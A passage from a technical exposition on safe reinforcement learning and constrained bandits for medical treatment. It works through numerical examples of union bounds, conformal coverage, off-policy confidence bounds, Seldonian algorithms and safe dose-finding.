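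Limiting the expected number of injuries also limits the chance that any occur. Wachi and colleagues use the union bound to show that if the expected number of violations is at most 0.05, the chance of any violation is at most 5%. The overdosing program shows that the reverse is false, since a 5% limit on the chance of any violation does not keep the expected number at or below 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitably chosen limit on expected total cost can imply a limit on the probability of a violation, but that the two are not equivalent.

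The shares need not be equal. A designer could reserve half of the 5% for the 30 sickest people, who have the most to gain from a higher dose. They would each get a δ of 1 in 1,200, and the other 270 people would each get 1 in 10,800. If nobody knows how many people will enroll, the shares can follow a series with a finite sum, such as one proportional to 1/i² for person i, which keeps the total within 5% however many enroll. But the first person then gets a δ of 3% and the 300th gets about 1 in 3 million, so the largest risk falls on the person treated when the program has the least data. The union bound holds for any of these divisions, and choosing among them is an ethical decision.

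Repeated treatment makes the shares smaller still. If each of the 300 people receives 30 doses, a 95% chance of no violation requires a δ of 1 in 180,000 per dose. Rates this low have to be estimated from a model of how toxicity varies, since 300 people are far too few to confirm them by counting violations.

### What "high probability" refers to

Papers often call a learning method safe "with high probability" when the probability refers to the learner's estimates rather than to what happens to each person. The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the expected cost of every episode below a limit, with high probability. The guarantee can fail if the program gets unlucky data or samples an unlucky set of possible models. If each episode were one patient's treatment, many patients could exceed the limit even while the guarantee held, because the limit applies to the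 expected cost and not to each patient's actual cost.

Like Dragazis and Pacchiano, Lu and Yi keep the two probabilities apart. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the learning data, their algorithm returns a policy under which the total cost exceeds the budget with probability at most δ. A small δ means little if ζ is large. Suppose that δ is 1% per person, ζ is 5%, and a misled program harms everybody in the worst case. The expected number of people harmed among 300 could then be as high as

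0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 300 ≈ 18,

of whom 15 are harmed because the estimate is wrong. Cutting δ to 1 in 6,000 would remove nearly all of the other three and none of the 15.

Even a promise that holds with probability one can be about the learner rather than each person. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies a program that chooses among several options, some of which can fail. The simplest version of the algorithm picks options at random and drops each one the first time it fails. With probability one, it eventually drops every unsafe option and keeps every option that never fails. If an option injures 10% of people, the program uses it ten times on average, including the use that injures someone and causes the program to drop it. With five such options, five people are injured before the program becomes safe.

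The designer also has to ask when a promise takes effect. Wachi and colleagues separate methods that guarantee safety during learning from methods that guarantee it only after the policy has settled. Of the methods they list that learn through live interaction under a limit on expected total cost, only one guarantees safety during learning. If a program is still learning when it treats its 300th patient, a guarantee that starts afterwards protects none of the 300. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats safety in training and safety in deployment as separate problems and recommends different tools for each.

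### Promises without assumptions

Dragazis and Pacchiano can make a promise for each Xᵢ because they assume a particular form for how toxicity depends on the records and a limit on how widely it varies. If these assumptions are wrong, the promise may not hold. Conformal methods, such as Jin and Egami's treatment rule, rely only on the much weaker assumption that new people come from the same population as earlier ones, or more precisely that the order in which people arrive carries no information.

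The same queue argument can give a range for each person's toxicity. The method ranks its prediction errors for earlier patients whose results it did not learn from, finds a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of new people, and extends the range that far above and below each new prediction.

The 95% is an average over people. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose blood pressure predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of an error rate of 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could object to calling this a 5% error rate.

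What a patient wants is a range that is right 95% of the time for people with exactly the same records:

P(Y is in the range given X = x) ≥ 95% for practically every x.

Vovk proved that no method can usefully provide this without further assumptions when the records contain continuous measurements, such as exact weight or kidney function. If a method satisfied the formula for every possible population, its ranges would be infinitely long with probability at least 95%. Practically no earlier patient has exactly the same measurements as the new one, so the data cannot rule out a population in which people with these exact measurements react completely differently. A method that assumes nothing, not even that similar people tend to react similarly, has to allow for that population.

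The result does not apply to records with only a few possible values, such as those containing only sex and smoking status, because many earlier patients then match the new one exactly. But matching on only two facts gives the individual weak protection.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker goal of being right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use a method that is right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all of its errors fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population, the error rate in that group is only 5%. This makes the ranges much wider than ordinary 95% ranges, but Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do substantially better. The goal is hard to meet because it covers every group of that size, including groups of people with nothing in common.

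The average error rate limits how high the error rate can be for most individuals. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives a bound from Markov's inequality. If the overall error rate is at most 1%, then at least 90% of people have an error rate of 10% or less, because otherwise the average would exceed 1%. If the overall error rate is 5%, the bound for 90% of people rises to 50%, and the bound for 95% of people rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

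### Protecting chosen groups

If the designer names the groups in advance, useful guarantees are possible again. Vovk's solution is to rank errors separately within each category, such as men and women. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend this to groups that overlap, so that a young woman with weak kidneys can count as a member of three groups. Their ranges cover each group at least as often as promised, and the excess is at most

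number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population),

where n is the number of earlier patients. With 20 groups and 10,000 patients, a group that makes up 10% of the population gets between 95% and 97% coverage. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also handles groups whose membership is itself a matter of probability.

A 95% promise needs at least 19 earlier patients in each group. With 19, the largest earlier error covers a new member of the group with probability 19/20. With 18, the probability is 18/19, which is just under 95%. A δ of 1% needs at least 99 patients, and a whole-run promise to 300 people, which requires a δ of 1 in 6,000, needs 5,999. A new drug does not have that many earlier patients, so such a promise has to rest on assumptions about toxicity.

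Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers in two groups of volunteers, one of 400 people and one of 658. A standard conformal method covered high-risk patients less often than promised in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, forecasting model and coverage level, although its overall coverage was as promised. In one case, the researchers calibrated ranges separately for people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, and ranges that should have covered 95% of results covered 58% because there were too few such people to calibrate on. In another, they used one margin for everybody, and ranges that should have covered 90% of results covered 83% among patients with more severe dementia. The forecasts make larger errors for these patients, so adding more people to the common pool would not help.

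The researchers' corrections raised these figures to 93% and 90%, but made the ranges about 1.6 and 2.1 times as wide as the common ones. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that protecting the most difficult group can also widen the ranges for everyone. In a dosing program, a wider toxicity range means a lower dose, so people who would have tolerated the drug well may get too little of it.

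### Matching the promise to the harm

A promise about the average is enough for effects that are mild, common and reversible, such as annoyance at a badly timed walking message. For an unpleasant but temporary effect such as nausea, it is reasonable to limit the expected cost of every decision, which stops the program from concentrating the nausea in a few people. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns that limits on expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence. A serious injury from which people recover therefore calls for a realized-cost constraint with a stated δ per person, and a permanent injury or death caused by the treatment calls for a limit on the whole run.

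Like other absolute limits, a whole-run limit works best for events that are rare under the baseline. If the disease itself kills 1% of patients during the study, the chance that at least one of 300 patients dies is 95%, even if the program makes no mistakes. In that case, the designer has to limit counterfactual harm instead.

Promising a safe outcome with probability one is seldom realistic. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts a small probability of violation, in part because in some systems no policy is certain to be safe. But a designer can rule out actions with certainty. For example, the software can refuse any dose above a fixed maximum, or any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Zhao argues that large penalties in the reward should not be the only way to enforce such exclusions, because a program that maximizes reward may accept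 the penalty for a large enough benefit.

Every strict limit also requires a safe option for when no treatment qualifies. A program can safely withhold a message encouraging someone to walk, but not insulin from someone who depends on it. Suppose 5% of untreated patients develop a serious complication, and a drug lowers this to 1% but injures another 2%. Among 300 people, about nine would be seriously harmed with the drug and 15 without it. A 1% limit on injuries from the drug would forbid the safer choice. When withholding treatment is dangerous, the limit has to cover harm from the untreated disease too, and δ can't be lower than the risk of the safest available option.

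## Establishing a first action known to be safe

A designer cannot guarantee a limit on harm without an action known to meet that limit, and a learning program cannot find the first such action by itself. Suppose a program must give its first patient one of 20 untested drugs that nobody knows anything about. If it picks at random, the chance of injury is 5% when one drug is harmful and 100% when all of them are. All 20 could be harmful, so the designer cannot guarantee a risk below 100%, however the program chooses.

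A good result for drug 1 in the first patient gives no information about drug 2 without an assumption that links the two drugs. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, conclude that without prior knowledge nobody can guarantee the safety of the first step or of later ones. Their method therefore starts from a *safe set* of actions already known to satisfy the constraint. They also require that each of these actions lead only to situations in which another safe action is available. A drug that is harmless to start but dangerous to stop does not meet this requirement if the supply might run out.

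Doing nothing is not always safe either. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a simple system, such as a heated room, that must stay within a safe range:

next deviation = a × current deviation + b × control + noise.

If the room starts exactly at the target temperature, leaving the heater off keeps the expected temperature there. But after the first draft of cold air, the room is no longer at the target. If a and b are completely unknown, any heater setting, including off, could take the temperature out of range. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume some initial information about both numbers. A doctor who withholds treatment from a sick patient likewise needs to know how fast the disease progresses.

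### Sources of a first safe action

Standard care is the usual starting point, because clinicians have already watched many people receive it. But that experience mostly shows how patients respond on average, so a particular patient may still react badly. Giving everyone the same treatment also provides no information about the alternatives.

A near-zero dose is safe only if harm grows with the dose, and it has nearly the same drawbacks as a zero dose. First-in-human trials combine a low starting dose with evidence from animals.

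Animal and laboratory studies let researchers observe dangerous doses without exposing a person. Roderick and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a tightrope walker who practices on a rope a few feet off the ground before walking a high one. Their method needs an upper limit, Δ, on the sum of the absolute differences in probability between corresponding outcomes on the two ropes. Δ is zero if the ropes are identical. The probability of any one event can differ by at most Δ/2, so if a dose injures 1% of animals and Δ between animals and people is 0.04, it injures at most 3% of people. However, nobody can measure Δ between rats and people until people take the drug.

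A simulator with a stated error has the same weakness. If it predicts that a dose will lower a patient's glucose to 100 mg/dL, with an error of at most 20, the designer has to plan for 80. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies in simulation, guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of scenarios violates the safety constraints or falls short of a declared reward. For a policy fixed in advance, only 299 random scenarios without a failure are needed for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Because the scenarios are simulated, the guarantee doesn't limit the share of real patients for whom the policy could fail.

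Hospitals have many past records from real patients. These records can support a new policy only if the designer can work out how it would have performed on patients whom doctors treated differently.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. The most common technique is *importance weighting*. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients whose doctors chose between two doses at random, giving the high dose to 20%. The designer wants to know what would happen if half the patients got the high dose.

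| Dose | Patients | Recovered | Share in the records | Share under the new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 480 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| High | 200 | 160 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The weight is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each high-dose patient counts as 2.5 people, because the new policy would give that dose 2.5 times as often. The estimated recovery rate is

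(480 × 0.625 + 160 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 70%,

compared with 64% in the records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the technique as selecting the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy.

For safety, the designer needs a value that the new policy is very likely to reach, called a *lower confidence bound*. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a formula for the margin of error based on Hoeffding's inequality:

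margin = b × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of records and b is the range of the weighted outcomes, here 2.5. With 1,000 records and δ = 5%, the margin is 11 percentage points, so the lower bound is 59%. The new policy might be worse than the old one, and the designer should not adopt it yet. With 10,000 records and the same rates, the margin shrinks to 3.4 points and the bound rises to almost 67%, which is above the old rate even after allowing for the uncertainty in that rate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such intervals as a check before deployment, since a wide interval means that the data cannot support a confident claim.

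### Why rare actions defeat the bound

Now suppose the doctors gave the high dose to only 1% of patients. Each high-dose patient gets a weight of 50, and half the estimate depends on ten people. Hoeffding's margin grows to 215 percentage points, so the lower bound on the recovery rate is far below zero. The designer would need 400,000 records to get back to a margin of 11 points.

A better formula helps only a little. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses an empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for how much the weighted outcomes actually vary. If eight of the ten high-dose patients recovered, its margin would still be about 81 points. The underlying problem is a small *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 1,000 records are equivalent to 640 equally weighted ones in the first example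 and only 40 in the second.

Approximate bounds that assume a bell curve are narrower, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation* notes that researchers usually prefer them because strict bounds are too pessimistic. But approximate bounds can be dangerously optimistic for rare actions. If the high dose injures one person in 20, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten patients was injured, and the approximate bound would then imply that the high dose is harmless. This optimism matters more because, as Zhao warns, a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data give the least support.

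The problem is much worse for a series of decisions, because the method multiplies the weights of all the steps. *CoinDICE* (2020) calls the resulting variance the main difficulty for bounds of this kind. If a new policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, only about one record in 800 would match it on all of 30 decisions. *Doubly robust* methods reduce the variance by adding a model that predicts outcomes, but according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), their performance still depends on the effective sample size.

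### Reasons missing from the records

In the example, the doctors chose doses at random. In practice, doctors have reasons for the doses they choose. If some of those reasons also affect the outcome and are missing from the records, the result is *unmeasured confounding*.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients are frail, which the doctors can see but do not record. They give the high dose only to robust patients, who recover 80% of the time on either dose. Frail patients recover 48% of the time on the low dose and would recover 20% of the time on the high dose. These figures produce exactly the records in the table. But giving the high dose to a random half of all patients, which seemed to raise the recovery rate by six points to 70%, would lower it by seven points to 57%.

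More records make this error harder to notice. With 10,000 records, the lower bound of almost 67% would be nearly ten points above the true value, and the stated 95% confidence would be meaningless. Zhao adds that agreement between several estimation methods is not reassuring, because they may all share the same false assumption. Cautious learning algorithms that stay close to past practice cannot correct the error either.

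Randomization removes the problem. If a program draws each dose with known probabilities, a patient's frailty cannot influence the choice and the weights are correct. However, someone must first judge every dose in the draw safe enough to give.

### The Seldonian algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned confidence bounds into a general way of building learning algorithms. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behavior, g, which is zero or less when a policy is acceptable, and a tolerated failure probability, δ. The algorithm must satisfy

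P(g(policy returned from the data) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical version has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate, a policy that should perform well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found", and keep the existing treatment.

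The split is necessary because the candidate that looks best in one set of data may just have been lucky. Suppose 27 policies are all exactly at the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 75%. Testing only the chosen candidate on fresh data keeps the chance of a lucky pass at 5%.

For the test itself, a common choice is the bound from Student's t-test,

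upper bound = mean + t × standard deviation / √m,

where m is the number of cases in the second part and t is about 1.7 for δ = 5%. Suppose a candidate lowers the cost by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 test cases the bound is −0.003 and the candidate passes. With 50 it is +0.004, and the algorithm returns "no solution found" for the same improvement.

The t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it *quasi-Seldonian*. A strict bound needs far more data. In their invented example of predicting job applicants' ability without favoring one group, the version with the strict bound needed data on about 300,000 past applicants to return a solution more than half the time, compared with about 10,000 for the t-test version.

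The probability in the guarantee is taken over the data. If many hospitals ran the algorithm, each on its own records, at most 5% of them would receive an unacceptable policy, but an unlucky hospital would apply that policy to all of its patients. The answer "no solution found" also counts as safe, so a program that always gave it would satisfy the guarantee. A fair test must therefore report how often the algorithm returns a policy as well as how often it returns an unacceptable one. The guarantee covers only what the algorithm returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that another program has trained.

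### The simulated insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin injections before meals, in a simulator of human metabolism. A simulated adult with type 1 diabetes ate three meals a day of random sizes at random times. The dose followed a standard formula:

dose = (current glucose − 108) / CF + grams of carbohydrate / CR.

A doctor has to estimate CF and CR for each patient. For a glucose level of 158 mg/dL and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give 10 units of insulin, and these settings were close to the best for this patient. A CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5 give 12 units, and these settings often caused dangerously low glucose. The doctor's initial range included both pairs.

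Each day, the program drew a pair of settings at random from this range and recorded the patient's glucose. It then evaluated 27 narrower ranges, each a quarter of the size of the original, using only the days whose settings fell inside that range, about 19 out of 75. The researchers had fixed these candidates in advance, so the program did not split the data. It tested all of them with a union bound, dividing the δ of 5% among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original range. The constraint was that low glucose must be no worse on average than under the original range. Among the candidates that passed, the program chose the one with the best predicted glucose control. For comparison, the researchers also ran the program without the safety test.

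They repeated the experiment 200 times. The Seldonian program sometimes found a new range after one month of data and always did after five months. It never returned one that made low glucose worse. The program without the test often did when it had little data, although its objective also penalized low glucose. That program needed about 75 days before at least 95% of its choices were safe. The Seldonian program began returning solutions frequently at about the same point, so the test caused little delay. No failures in 200 runs is good evidence that the failure rate for this simulated patient was below about 1.5%. The researchers also simulated ten adults, with 32 runs for each, and reported failure rates well below 5%. But 32 runs are too few to confirm this for each adult, since a program with a failure rate of 9% could still have no failures in 32 runs.

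Both programs increased the time the patient spent with high glucose, which the constraint did not cover. When the researchers constrained high glucose instead, each of the 27 ranges either broke the constraint or worsened overall control, and the Seldonian program returned "no solution found" every time.

The experiment took its first action from the doctor's range of settings, which included dangerous doses, so it did not establish a first action known to be safe. The simulated patient received random settings from the whole range for weeks before the algorithm could recommend anything, and the guarantee was only that the next policy would be no worse on average than these random settings. For a real patient, the designer would have to show that every setting in the range was safe enough before collecting any data.

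### What the average still hides

Thomas and colleagues stress that their guarantee applies to an individual rather than a population, which is an advantage over most methods. But it still covers only an average over that person's days. Their measure of low glucose adds up the squared shortfall below 108 mg/dL, divided by 1,623. A patient who always stays at a healthy 99 mg/dL scores 0.050. A patient who stays at 108 for 49 days and at a dangerous 50 for one day scores 0.041 on average, so a switch from the first pattern to the second would satisfy the constraint. This did not happen in the experiment, where the Seldonian program always reduced the time spent below 70 mg/dL. The researchers also tested a constraint on that time directly, which would rule out the switch, although it counts a minute at 69 the same as a minute at 40.

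When the data come from many people, the average is over people instead of days. A version for training language models shows the same gap on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses human comparisons of responses to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. The method then trains a candidate language model under a pessimistic limit on harm and tests it on prompts held back from training. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average harm score over prompts is within the limit.

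In 30 runs with a small model, 1,000 training prompts and a δ of 10%, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. This only just supports the guarantee, because no failures in 30 runs is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. The researchers also compared their method with *Safe RLHF*, an earlier method that limits average harm without a confidence bound. They ran each method once at each of five limits, and the new method met all five while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's responses less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with the rest tied. It judged them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

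A response counts as harmful if its harm score is above zero, but the usual limit only requires the average score to be no higher than zero. A model would pass if three quarters of its responses scored −4 and one quarter scored +10, because the average would be −0.5. The trained models did much better than that, but the scoring model still rated between 1% and 3% of their responses as harmful. The guarantee also depends on the scoring model judging harm correctly and on future prompts resembling past ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. A hospital faces a similar risk if its future patients differ from its past ones.

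A designer can narrow the gap by bounding how much outcomes vary as well as their average. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, show how to do this from past records, before anyone receives the new policy. Suppose the bounds put average toxicity at no more than 4 and its standard deviation at no more than 2. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the share of people who score 10 or more is then at most

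2² / (2² + (10 − 4)²) = 10%.

Among 300 people this still allows an expected 30 injuries.

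## Learning across a sequence of people

Once a designer has a first safe action, a program can learn from each person and use what it learns to treat the next. The simplest case is a bandit problem, such as a clinic choosing one drug for each new patient. Later patients gain from what happened to earlier ones, so the designer has to decide how much the earlier ones may lose.

### Limiting the total loss

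Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Their constraint requires that, after every decision t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward per decision and α is the share that the company can afford to lose. The left side minus the right side is the *budget*. Each use of the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and each use of a much worse option reduces it.

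Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, extends a standard bandit method based on *upper confidence bounds*. For each option, the standard method calculates a range that very likely contains the true expected reward, then picks the option whose range has the highest upper end. An option can rank first because it is good or because it has had few trials, so the method explores without choosing at random. Before using the option, Conservative UCB adds the lower end of its range to the lower ends for all earlier choices. If the sum meets the limit, the algorithm uses the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline, and the budget grows.

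Suppose a clinic uses this algorithm with an α of 10%. The standard drug gives an average benefit of 50 points, and no drug gives less than zero. Each patient on the standard drug adds 5 points to the budget. After nine patients the budget is 45 points, so the tenth may receive a new drug that turns out to be worthless. The ten patients then have a total expected benefit of 450 points, exactly 90% of what the standard drug would have given them. The constraint holds, although the tenth patient has lost the whole benefit. Over 300 patients, the clinic could give 30 people a worthless drug. Good results allow more of these losses. If another new drug gives 60 points, each patient on it adds 15 points to the budget, so three such patients add enough to allow one worthless treatment.

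This is reasonable for revenue, because the same company receives all of it. In a clinic, different people gain and lose. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) makes the constraint stricter by applying it to the reward actually received, and suggests health care as a use. But the constraint still covers total reward, so one patient's gain can offset another's loss. The paper also assumes the baseline gives a known, constant reward, which no medical treatment does.

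Having to meet the limit after every decision does protect early patients as a group. Wu and colleagues also simulated Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm that has to meet the limit only at the end of the run. It had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds, because it could experiment first and make up the loss later.

In practice, nobody knows the baseline's average exactly, and a careless comparison can then block nearly all learning. Suppose the standard drug's average benefit is somewhere between 40 and 60 points. A program that compares the worst case for a new treatment with the best case for the standard one would require the new treatment's worst case to be at least 54 points, or 90% of 60. Even the standard drug would fail this test, because its worst case is 40. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this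 by estimating the difference between the two treatments directly, so that errors common to both cancel out. In simulations with 200 decisions per run and varied past data, estimating the treatments separately made the program fall back on the baseline 88% of the time. Estimating the difference directly reduced this to 19%, and also reassessing earlier decisions with the latest data reduced it to 0.5%.

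When the past data covered only the baseline, direct comparison alone left the program on the baseline 92% of the time, and reassessment reduced this to 12%. Without a constraint, the algorithm broke the limit in 16% of these runs. The constrained versions never broke it, but Cheng notes that no failures in 256 runs only shows that the failure rate in one setting is below about 1.2%. The limit applies to the sum of expected rewards, so bad luck can still push the actual total below it.

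### Limiting each person's expected loss

A stage-wise constraint prevents the program from saving up a budget and spending it on one patient. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require every decision to satisfy

P(expected reward of the chosen action ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ,

where b is slightly below the baseline's expected reward. In the clinic, a b of 45 points would rule out the worthless drug for the tenth patient, however well the first nine had done. A program that keeps every expected reward at or above 90% of the baseline also keeps the total above 90%. The tenth patient shows that the reverse is not true.

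The algorithm explores by mixing an action already known to be safe with a small amount of a random one. The permitted loss determines how much. In the simulation, b was 80% of the baseline's reward, which allowed mixtures of 78% safe action and 22% random action. As results accumulate, the algorithm finds other actions that are very likely at least as good as the baseline and uses those as the safe part of the mixture instead. Once it has gathered enough information, it uses the action that looks best whenever the lower end of that action's estimated reward range is above b. If b equaled the baseline's reward, the algorithm could not mix in anything uncertain, so learning requires some permitted loss.

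In 250 simulated runs, every decision stayed above b. The algorithm from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which limits only the total loss, fell below b early in learning. The stricter method lost more reward at first because it had to explore in small steps, but its losses slowed as its safe set grew.

Khezeli and Bitar suggest using the method to find the best combination of several treatments. The calculation assumes that a mixture's effect is the weighted average of the effects of its parts. This assumption can fail when drugs interact, since two drugs may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Khezeli and Bitar's δ covers only errors in the program's estimate of the expected reward, so a patient's actual outcome can still be far below b.

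The same reasoning applies to limits on harms such as toxicity. Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, argues that a clinical trial gains nothing by alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses. If two doses have expected toxicities of 4 and 16 and the limit is 10, alternating between them meets the limit on average. Chen counts only the amounts above the limit, so each high dose adds 6 to the total violation and the low doses don't offset it.

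However, Chen's algorithms are "doubly optimistic". They treat an option as safe until the data show otherwise, so they need no safe action to start from, but the evidence that an option is unsafe has to come from patients who receive it. With a fixed list of options, the total violation grows with the logarithm of the number of patients. With a continuous range of options, it can grow with the square root of that number. At that rate, the total for 10,000 patients is about ten times the total for 100, although the average per patient is a tenth as large.

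Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, go further and require only the final recommendation to be safe, within a small tolerance. In one of their examples, an option is nearly the best but very unsafe, and the algorithm rules it out by trying it until the danger is clear. This is sensible in a simulator or a laboratory, but it does not protect people who take part in the search.

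### Optimism about benefit, pessimism about cost

The program in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) uses the highest estimates of benefit and cost that are plausible given the data. The optimistic estimate of benefit leads it to try options that might be good, but the pessimistic estimate of cost keeps it from trying them until even their highest plausible expected cost is within the limit.

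The method starts from a known safe action, and how fast it learns depends on that action's *safety gap*, the distance between its cost and the limit. In one version, the program can choose between treatments at random, and the limit applies to the average cost over the draw. Suppose that the limit is 0.3, the safe treatment has an expected cost of 0.2, and a new treatment's expected cost could be as high as 1. The program can then give the new treatment with a probability of at most

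(0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%.

If the safe treatment's cost were 0.29, the probability would be only 1.4%, and learning about the new treatment would take much longer. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows in proportion to (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ and c₀ are the safe action's reward and cost, τ is the limit, and 1 is the highest possible reward. If r₀ is 0.5, this factor is 5 for a safe cost of 0.2 and 50 for a safe cost of 0.29. Standard care whose toxicity is already close to the limit is therefore a poor starting point for learning, even though it is safe.

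### Finding the largest safe dose

The methods above limit expected rewards or costs. High-Probability Constrained UCB, the algorithm that Dragazis and Pacchiano published in August 2026, limits what each patient actually suffers. Their model has a single drug and a dose anywhere between zero and full:

benefit = g × (expected benefit at full dose + noise)

toxicity = g × (expected toxicity at full dose + noise)

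Here, g is the fraction of the full dose's effect. In the basic version, each expected value is a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, and the program has to learn the weights. For each new patient, it does the following:

1. It finds the weights that best fit earlier patients' results.
2. It builds a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that remain plausible given those results.
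3. It takes the highest expected toxicity that any weights in the set give for this patient, and calculates the largest dose that would still be safe.
4. It takes the highest expected benefit in the same way. If this is positive, the patient gets the largest safe dose. If it is negative, the patient gets none.

The program explores in the fourth step. Suppose a patient's estimated benefit is −0.1, with a margin of error of 0.3. The drug will probably do this patient more harm than good, but its benefit could be as high as 0.2, so the program gives the largest safe dose. The constraint limits toxicity to the patient, but it doesn't protect against a drug that makes the illness worse. A designer who wants that protection has to include the worsening in the cost.

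The third step uses the dose formula from the earlier example of 300 people, with a margin of error, w, added to the estimated toxicity at full dose, m:

g × (m + w + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Dividing every number in that example by ten makes the limit and the mean toxicity both 1 and the noise scale, κ, 0.5, but leaves the doses the same. If the mean is known exactly, the program can give 40% of the full effect at δ = 1% and 32% at δ = 1 in 6,000. Limiting expected toxicity instead would allow the full dose, which puts half of the people who take it over the limit if the noise is symmetric.

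If the noise follows a bell curve, only about 0.12% of people exceed the limit at the 40% dose, and a program using the exact curve could give 46% and still keep the rate at 1%. The formula gives the lower dose because it is based only on the assumption that large deviations are no more common than in a bell curve.

Uncertainty about the mean reduces the dose further. A margin of 0.3 lowers it from 40% to 35%. Further learning restores those five percentage points but cannot raise the dose above 40%, because the remaining reduction protects against the noise. Only measurements that explain some of the noise, such as a blood test that predicts who will react badly, could allow a higher dose.

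Learning can also be slow. If all patients have the same mean toxicity of 1, but researchers know in advance only that it is at most 3, the first patient would get a dose of 22%. If δ′, the accepted chance that the estimates are wrong, is 5% and the tuning value is the one from Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the margin would fall to 0.3 after about 220 patients. The dose would reach 39% after 10,000 patients.

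Patients with unusual records wait longest. If patients with a rare kidney condition need a separate weight, and only 11 of the first 220 patients had the condition, the next patient with it would get about 25%, even if the true toxicity were the same for them as for everyone else. This protects them from injury but also gives them less of the benefit.

### Assumptions behind the dose

Unlike Pacchiano and colleagues, Dragazis and Pacchiano do not require the designer to supply a safe action, because their assumptions provide one. The zero dose is safe, and the known upper bound on mean toxicity also gives a small first dose that is safe. If the bound is wrong, that dose may endanger the first patient.

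The program also needs the dose-response curve, which links the dose to g and is the same for everybody. Suppose the designer believes the effect is proportional to the dose, but it is actually proportional to the square root of the dose. A dose of 40% then has 63% of the full effect. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 12% of people would exceed the limit, although the designer promised 1%. More patients would not necessarily correct this, because the program learns the weights but does not update the curve.

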